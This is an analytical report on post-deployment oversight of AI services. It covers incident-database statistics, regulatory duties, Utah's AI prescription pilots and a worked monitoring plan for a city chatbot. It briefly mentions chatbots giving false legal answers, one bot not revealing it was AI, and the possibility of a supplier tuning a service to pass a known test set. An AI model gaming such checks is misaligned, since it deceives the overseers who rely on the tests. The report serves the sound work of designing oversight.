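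## How often each channel finds failures: the incident data

The cases so far are the ones with the best public records, so they show how each channel works but not how often it finds failures. Incident databases hold enough entries to attempt a count. In the most direct count, Mumtaz and colleagues found that operators' internal monitoring had detected only 5% of the incidents they examined. That figure probably reflects which failures become public more than who finds them.

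### A count of 480 incidents

Mumtaz and colleagues started with a 1,365-record snapshot of the AI Incident Database. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after deployment, which left 1,123. Removing deliberate misuse and pure misinformation left 568, and removing scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other loosely related cases left 480. These exclusions suit a study of monitoring because a scammer who uses a deepfake has no reason to monitor it for harm. The remaining incidents still cover far more than chatbots and voice systems.

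Internal monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings revealed the other 456, but the study gives no separate totals for them, so it doesn't show whether users find more failures than journalists do. It also has no obvious category for staff who notice failures but aren't part of the operator's monitoring, such as the Commonwealth Bank employees who noticed rising calls.

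If the 480 were a random sample of all failures, the true internal share would probably lie between 3% and 7%. A bigger uncertainty is how the researchers determined who detected each incident. They say each record includes the detection method, but the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* doesn't mention that field. If their program inferred it from news stories, it may have credited journalists with detecting failures that customers or staff had noticed first.

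### What the compliance scores measure

The same study checked each incident against nine provisions from the EU AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. A program searched the news reports and database fields for evidence and classed each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking evidence. The researchers didn't compare the program's results with experts' judgements, but they recommend doing so in future work.

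EU law requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to keep collecting data on how the systems perform in use, a duty called post-market monitoring. The program classified 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as at least partially compliant with this duty, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). The comparison is partly circular because the program checked for two signs of compliance, the detection method and keywords about monitoring, and any incident detected by internal monitoring already had the first.

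The NIST score is a somewhat better test because it also covers how organisations respond, communicate and assign responsibility. On it, 95.8% of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, against 58.1% of the others. The ratio between the two groups falls from about 17 to less than two. Some of the remaining difference may be real, since an organisation that monitors its system has probably prepared for failures in other ways too.

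"Compliant" is also too strong a word for what the program measured. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so nobody involved in an earlier incident could have complied with or violated it. A low score mostly means that the news reports contained no sign of monitoring, and reporters seldom have reason to describe a company's transcript reviews. New York's agency, for example, reviewed its chatbot's answers every week, but most of the detail became public only through an audit.

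The study also found some recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of incidents, usually after harm and under outside pressure. The program identified these by keywords such as "recall" and "shutdown", so it could have counted a demand for a shutdown as a shutdown. The figure also covers only failures that became news. Withdrawing a product makes a failure more newsworthy, so the share among all failures could be lower.

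### How a failure reaches a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) sets out six steps between a failure and a database entry. The examples below are invented.

| Step | What has to happen | A failure that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and somebody can detect it | A tenant believes a chatbot's false statement and never learns the truth |
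| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | A manager blames overtime on a busy season instead of the robots |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | A caller remembers a wrong answer but has no recording |
| Disclosure | The record reaches somebody who reports it | A company finds an error in its transcripts, fixes it and tells nobody |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper covers the failure in a language few contributors read |
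| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A robot is too slow to be worth its cost but harms nobody |

If only half of the remaining failures passed each step, one in 64 would reach a database. The chances vary widely between failures. An American chatbot's shocking answer is very likely to be recorded if it goes viral. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody there can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

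The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them, mostly articles they had happened to read. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news automatically and sorts it with language models, but it can treat articles about one event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. The researchers searched it for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots were linked to self-harm and found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and stories about general trends, three individual cases remained. A database can therefore miss most failures and count some of the others several times.

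Databases are even less useful for measuring delays. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the disclosures of the companies involved. It dates each incident from when the harm began if the records give that date, and otherwise uses the date the database gives for the incident. Neither is the date the operator learned of the failure, so an analyst can't calculate a detection delay from them.

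### How far off the 5% could be

The public record under-represents failures that operators fix internally, and the size of this bias depends on one unknown number. Suppose that a failure found by outsiders is *k* times as likely to become public as one found by internal monitoring. The public record contains 24 internally found incidents and 456 others, a ratio of 1 to 19. For every 19 failures that outsiders found, there would then have been *k* that internal monitoring found:

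True internal share = *k* ÷ (*k* + 19)

| How much likelier externally found failures are to become public (*k*) | True share found internally |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 5% |
| 5 times | 21% |
| 10 times | 34% |
| 19 times | 50% |
| 50 times | 72% |
| 100 times | 84% |

Nobody has measured *k*, but the six steps suggest that it could be large. A failure that somebody has found has already passed detection, so five steps remain. If an externally found failure were twice as likely as an internally found one to pass each of them, *k* would be 32 and the true internal share would be 63%. If it were one and a half times as likely, *k* would be about eight and the share would be 29%. The advantage is probably greatest at disclosure, because a customer who posts a screenshot has already disclosed the failure, while a company that finds its own error has an incentive not to.

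The 5% figure is therefore consistent with internal monitoring finding a small minority of failures or a large majority. It does support the narrower claim that the public seldom learns of AI failures through the operator's monitoring.

### Microsoft's internal log

An operator's own log avoids much of this bias because it includes failures that never made the news. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. Automatic monitors detected 61.7% of them, and people, including engineers and customers, reported the other 38.3%. Some of those people worked for Microsoft, so the company itself found more than 61.7% of the incidents. To reconcile that share with the 5% in the public data, *k* would have to be at least 31.

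But the two datasets count different things. Chen and colleagues also analysed a smaller set of severe incidents in detail. About half involved slow or unreliable service, and 36% involved failed deployments, in which a model or the resources it needed didn't start properly. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a broken content filter, and users often reported those incidents. So the overall share of incidents that monitors detected is weak evidence that they catch wrong answers. In addition, 19 of the 36 public failures in Bajaj's dataset set off no alert.

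The monitors for generative AI were also less developed than those for Microsoft's other cloud services, where people reported only 13.7% of incidents. Many were adapted from older tools, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. False alarms made up 11% of the incidents reported by monitors and 6.6% of those reported by people. Excluding them lowers the monitors' share only slightly, to about 61%. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which withheld the number of incidents. Monitoring may well have improved since early 2024.

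A much smaller study, *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), points the other way. It examines silent failures in one AI agent system and reports that 70% were discovered from the user's side, despite extensive automatic checks. The paper cautions that the operator may have been unusually attentive. It also acknowledges that its count omits undiscovered failures, as do Bajaj's collection and Microsoft's log.

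### A comparison with computer intrusions

Investigators of computer break-ins have better figures because they work from case files instead of news reports. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that Mandiant, a security firm within Google Cloud, investigated in 2025.

| Who first alerted the organisation | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
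| An outside body | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

The internal share had risen from 43% in 2024. A single average can mislead, because extortionists have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom (see the ransomware column). A year with more ransomware would therefore lower the internal share even if organisations were just as good at spotting intruders. Excluding cases where the attacker made contact, organisations found 60% of all intrusions and 73% of ransomware attacks themselves.

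Mandiant has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells investigations and helps clients prepare for attacks. Kutscher (2026), the vice president in charge of its consulting business, recommends broader monitoring in the *M-Trends 2026* announcement. It isn't obvious which way this interest would push the figures, since a low share of internal detections suggests that organisations need help and a rising share suggests that the help works. The choice of cases is a clearer problem, because an intrusion that a company's own team stops within an hour probably never becomes a Mandiant investigation. The 52% figure may therefore understate the share of intrusions that organisations detect themselves.

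These shares don't predict who will detect chatbot failures, because intruders can leave technical traces, such as unfamiliar software or unusual logins, while a false statement about housing law leaves only an ordinary transcript. But security investigators can report who detected an intrusion and how long it took. In 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days (122 in espionage cases), but no comparable figure exists for AI services.

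### Who acts after a failure

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. In 2023, the database's editors had begun tagging official responses from the organisations responsible. Only 48 incidents had a tagged response, and 97% of the tagged reports didn't meet the database's definition of an official response. Most recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and others, or remarks a company had made when a journalist or regulator asked. The researchers found only five official, proactive responses, including a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages within a day of its launch.

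Companies may have responded in the other cases too, since many prefer to answer through the press. The official responses admitted the problem and promised improvement without explaining what had gone wrong or what would change. Richards and colleagues also found that incidents in which one organisation had both built and run the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the 48 incidents with tagged responses. They conclude that an identifiable culprit doesn't guarantee accountability. That may be right, but the gap is only about six incidents and could be chance.

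Popchanovska and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 9,705 entries from three databases. A language model extracted the reported responses from one news article per entry and sorted those in 6,893 entries into categories. The results varied by database:

| Response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or governments | 34–45% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
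| Compensation or commercial restrictions | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

In these figures, news reports about a failure mention outside authorities more often than they mention the operator restricting its system. That partly reflects what newspapers cover. Filing a lawsuit counts as legal action even if the suit achieves nothing, and courts work in public, while companies usually make technical fixes in private. Chen and colleagues report that Microsoft's engineers dealt with 15% of severe incidents by restoring an earlier version of the software or its settings and 22% with improvised fixes, while another 20% cleared up on their own. Few of these incidents would have been reported in the news.

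The share of entries with a restriction or withdrawal is also less than half of the 57.5% that Mumtaz and colleagues reported. The definitions and samples differ, but much of the gap is probably because Popchanovska and colleagues generally used only the first article linked to each incident, which often appears before the operator has decided what to do. An entry based on The Markup's first story about New York's chatbot would not include a withdrawal, because the city didn't take the chatbot down until 677 days later.

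The category is too broad for counting rollbacks. One of its examples is OpenAI changing how ChatGPT answers personal questions and adding reminders to take a break, which is closer to a repair. The category can also include restrictions that a company announced but never carried out, because the researchers recorded what articles reported without checking whether companies followed through.

Even the share of incidents with no reported response depends on the source. The model found no response in 5% of entries from the AI Incident Database, 18% from the AIAAIC repository (another public collection), and 35% from the OECD's monitor. The OECD's higher share doesn't necessarily mean that companies were less responsive, because the monitor automatically collects articles, including some about possible dangers, where there may be nothing to respond to yet. The low share of denials calls for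 similar caution, because newspapers rarely have anything to report when a company avoids a problem by saying nothing.

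## What this implies for oversight after deployment

Even under the newest rules, most of the operators described so far would have had no legal duty to check their AI services' answers. Monitoring duties in the EU and the United States apply mainly to systems that help decide something about a person, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit. New York's chatbot misstated the law to landlords, but the landlords made the decisions themselves. Oversight of services like this is therefore largely up to their operators.

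### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU AI Act's monitoring duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, operators of these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out, monitor the system in use, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend the system, which means they cannot leave it running while they work on a repair.

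Article 72 requires suppliers to carry out post-market monitoring, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* gives the reporting deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases. The definition of a serious incident covers harm that has happened but not near misses. Sharon Maxwell recognised Tessa's diet advice as dangerous, so her screenshots alone would probably have counted as a near miss.

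In July 2026 the EU postponed part of this through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Article 26 now applies from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as decisions about benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, so the two articles probably have little practical effect before the end of 2027. High-risk systems already in use by the postponed dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

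According to the law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system can be high-risk either as a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment, such as a lift, or because it serves one of the purposes listed in the Act. A drive-thru bot fits neither category, but a hotel's luggage robot might qualify under the first if a fault could injure a guest. However, the July amendment moved AI in machinery to a separate law, which the Commission must bring into line with the Act by August 2028. It also specifies that convenience and service efficiency are not safety functions, which would exclude an in-room assistant like Churi.

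The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives draft examples of which public-service systems are high-risk. A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular benefit claim is high-risk, while a system that matches people with suitable support services is not. The same false statement about eligibility could therefore come from a high-risk system if an official reads it and an unregulated one if the claimant does, even though the claimant is less likely to spot the mistake. A chatbot that sorts emergency mental-health contacts by urgency is also high-risk, but Tessa, which offered a prevention programme, probably wouldn't have been.

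The EU AI Act mainly requires ordinary chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Law & More's *Chatbot rules under the EU AI Act* says this may be "close to the whole story" for a standard support bot. Disclosure would have helped the Cursor customer who didn't suspect that Sam was a bot, but it wouldn't have made Sam's answer correct.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites the continuous monitoring requirements for US federal agencies in memo M-25-21 from the White House budget office. The memo doesn't bind cities or companies. Its strictest rules concern "high-impact" AI, broadly systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The America.gov chatbot is federal, but it probably isn't high-impact while it only gives information. The planned version that completes Medicare applications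 comes closer to meeting the definition.

NIST's voluntary risk framework recommends planning for monitoring, user feedback and the removal of failing systems. A NIST report by Rao and colleagues, which also imposes no duties, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories, from whether a system still works as intended to its effects on society, and describes best practice as "nascent". Its open questions include who should monitor and how often, so even a conscientious operator has no agreed method to follow.

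The table assumes that each service operated where the rule applies.

| Rule | Hotel robot | Drive-thru bot | City advice bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Articles 26, 72 and 73 | Only if a fault could injure someone, and then mainly through machinery law | No | Probably not, unless it helps decide who gets a benefit |
| EU duty to disclose AI | Yes, unless it is obvious | Yes, unless it is obvious | Yes, unless it is obvious |
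| US budget office memo | No | No | No, because a city is not a federal agency |
| NIST risk framework | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### Measures and the gaps they fill

An operator can catch confident false statements with little effort by testing the service on questions with settled answers. The operator writes the questions, has a specialist confirm the answers, and puts the questions to the service every week in several wordings. A supplier could tune the service to pass a list it has seen, so the operator should keep some questions secret and replace others regularly.

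Reading a sample of transcripts covers questions that nobody thought to put on the list. To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, the operator can have two specialists read the same transcripts separately. If one finds 10 errors, the other finds 8, and 5 appear on both lists, then:

Estimated total = 10 × 8 ÷ 5 = 16

The two readers together found 13, so about three remain. This estimate assumes that the readers' mistakes are unrelated, and it will be too low if both misunderstand a rule in the same way.

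People need a way to complain without going through the AI service. At Who Gives A Crap, a customer wrote to check a price and got another wrong answer from an AI agent. A complaint that a chatbot has misstated a rule should go to a person who can have the answer checked and the service switched off. The operator should also accept reports from people who noticed a mistake before it caused harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

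Employees could report problems to somebody outside the project, protected by a ban on retaliation that also covers supplier staff such as AllHere's engineers. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers before they use high-risk AI at work, but it doesn't require them to collect what workers notice afterwards. Counting staff interventions, as suggested for the hotel robots, would help here too.

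Outside testers need the operator's help to check a service that files applications. The operator could give them accounts for invented applicants, permission to run automated tests and a promise not to sue. Auditors may also need real records, with names removed.

The contract should cover supplier changes like the one that let Tessa generate answers. It could require notice and consent before such a change, followed by a full run of the test questions. A small charity may have little power to demand this from a supplier that works for free, and the supplier may not control updates to the underlying model. Running the test questions every week offers some protection against changes made without notice.

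An operator that publishes an accuracy rate should also publish the counts behind it, including how many answers it reviewed. A voice-ordering operator should also state whose help it counts as an intervention, which Presto's investors needed to know.

All of this produces evidence, but an operator can still decide afterwards that the results are good enough. Setting a threshold in advance makes that harder. McDonald's, for instance, did not announce a figure at which it would end its test with IBM.

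### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how an operator can start with heavy review and reduce it over time. In October 2026 the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

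Each stage gives patients less protection than the one before. Suppose that 2% of the AI's prescriptions are unsuitable and that physicians recognise every unsuitable one they review. In the first stage, they would stop about two before the patients received them. In the second, they would find about eight, but some of those patients might already have started treatment. If the weekly sample then covered a tenth of prescriptions, about nine in ten unsuitable ones would go unreviewed.

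A patient count alone is a weak reason to relax review. As with New York's transcripts, 100 cases without an error can't rule out an error rate close to 3%, and an unusual skin condition that resembles acne may not appear among the first 100 patients. It would be safer to require both a minimum number of patients and a maximum number of rejected prescriptions before moving to the next stage.

An earlier Utah pilot shows why the first stage matters. Doctronic's AI handles renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases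 and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Physicians therefore disagreed with six or seven recommended renewals per 100 requests (72 × 0.09), though some of the disagreements may have been minor. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review.

Doctors have objected to the renewal pilot. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had not consulted it and argued that every refill calls for clinical judgement. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the state sent a day later. The consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that in such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". It does, and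 this is also how the pilots are meant to save money, since having a physician approve every prescription indefinitely adds cost. The risk is easier to accept if poor results in a weekly sample return the service to full physician approval.

The acne pilot's contract covers several of the gaps described above. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla responsible for monitoring and bars its terms of service from disclaiming liability for medical harm caused by the AI's output. Amendments to its safety protocol need written approval signed by all parties. State-vetted auditors can receive patient records with identifying details removed. The agreement lasts 12 months unless the parties extend it.

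### A worked plan for a city advice bot

An invented city runs a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a month about business, housing and employment rules. The city defines a serious error as a false statement that could lead somebody to break the law or lose money, a home or a job. It adopts this plan before launch:

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Test set | 100 questions with answers confirmed by city lawyers, each in three wordings, each wording asked twice a week |
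| Transcript sample | 600 answers a month, chosen at random and read by staff who know the law |
| Complaints | A reviewer checks any reported false answer by the end of the next working day |
| Blocking a subject | If two of a question's six weekly answers contain a serious error, the chatbot stops answering on that subject by the end of the next working day |
| Pausing the service | If the monthly sample contains eight serious errors, the chatbot goes offline within two working days |
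| Person who decides | Helen Park, deputy commissioner for business services, or her named stand-in |

Park can keep the chatbot online after it reaches the limit only if she publishes her reasons under her own name. If she does nothing, it goes offline. This default matters because a busy official can easily postpone a decision to switch something off.

The test set detects frequent errors quickly. If the chatbot gets a question wrong half the time, the chance of at least two wrong answers out of six, enough to trigger a block, is 89% in one week and 99% within two weeks. An error that occurs one time in ten would trigger a block in only 11% of weeks, though a single wrong answer would still prompt a repair. To restore a blocked subject, the chatbot must answer 60 test questions on it without a serious error. If it still made serious errors 5% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance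 of passing (0.95^60). These figures assume that the answers are independent.

For the transcript sample, the city has to choose a limit that a good month won't reach by chance. If a share *p* of answers contain serious errors, then:

Chance of a pause = 1 − the sum, for *i* from 0 to 7, of C(600, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(600 − *i*)

C(600, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers out of 600. The sum is the chance of finding seven or fewer serious errors.

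| True rate of serious errors | Expected number in 600 answers | Chance of reaching the limit in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 1% |
| 1% | 6 | 26% |
| 2% | 12 | 91% |
| 3% | 18 | Over 99% |

The city has decided it can tolerate a serious-error rate of 0.5%. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only half, a chatbot with a true rate of 2% looks like one with a rate of 1%, and the chance of a pause in a given month falls from 91% to 26%.

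After six months without a pause, the city could follow Utah's example and read 300 answers a month instead of 600. It would also have to lower the limit, say to five serious errors. An acceptable chatbot would still reach that limit in only about 2% of months, but a chatbot with a 2% error rate would reach it in 72% of months, compared with 91% under the full sample. The city would return to reading 600 answers after any major change by the supplier.

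At three minutes per answer, checking the monthly sample takes 30 hours. Software can compare the 600 weekly test answers with the confirmed ones and refer doubtful cases to a person. If it refers a tenth of them, checking those takes another three hours a week. The routine would take roughly a quarter of a full-time job, plus the lawyers' time to write the test set and keep it current. A town whose chatbot gets 300 questions a month could read every answer.

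### Objections to heavier monitoring

Some services don't need a plan like this because their errors are minor and obvious, so customers will find them with little harm done. A driver who gets the wrong burger can hand it back at the window, and the restaurant can learn a lot by counting replaced orders. The 5% figure for internal monitoring covers only failures that became public, so it doesn't contradict this. But the same service can make both obvious and hidden errors. Woolworths' customers noticed Olive's stories about its mother before anyone reported its wrong prices. Operators should therefore base the level of monitoring on the worst plausible error, even if most errors are harmless.

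Transcript review also puts users' privacy at risk. People may tell a city chatbot about debts, an illness or their immigration status, and removing names doesn't always prevent somebody from identifying them. Test questions involve no real users, which is a good reason to rely on them as much as possible. In the worked plan, reviewers read 6% of answers, so the city should tell users about the review, remove personal details beforehand and set a date for deleting the records. Some services may be so sensitive that only a few clinicians or lawyers should read any transcripts.

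Strict thresholds can end useful services early. If the invented city had set its limit at four serious errors instead of eight, an acceptable chatbot would reach it in 35% of months and almost certainly at least once a year. With a limit of eight, the chance of reaching it within a year is about 13%. A pause also deprives residents of correct answers and may send them to a worse source. The city can reduce this harm by blocking single subjects first and by comparing the chatbot with the alternative. Canada's auditors found that telephone staff also gave many wrong answers about taxes, so sending every question to a call centre would not necessarily improve accuracy.

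More reports won't help if an operator doesn't want to act, and this is the hardest objection to answer. New York's technology agency had plenty of evidence and still rejected all of the auditors' recommendations. A threshold an operator sets for itself has the same weakness, since a mayor who can adopt one can also drop it. Publishing the threshold makes dropping it more embarrassing but doesn't prevent it.

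An expiry date may work better, because someone then has to decide to continue the service. Utah's agreement, for example, ends after 12 months unless the parties extend it. A one-year limit on New York's beta test would have forced a decision in October 2024, about half a year after journalists had published the chatbot's false answers. Adams might well have renewed the test anyway, but his administration would have had to justify keeping a chatbot known to give false answers.
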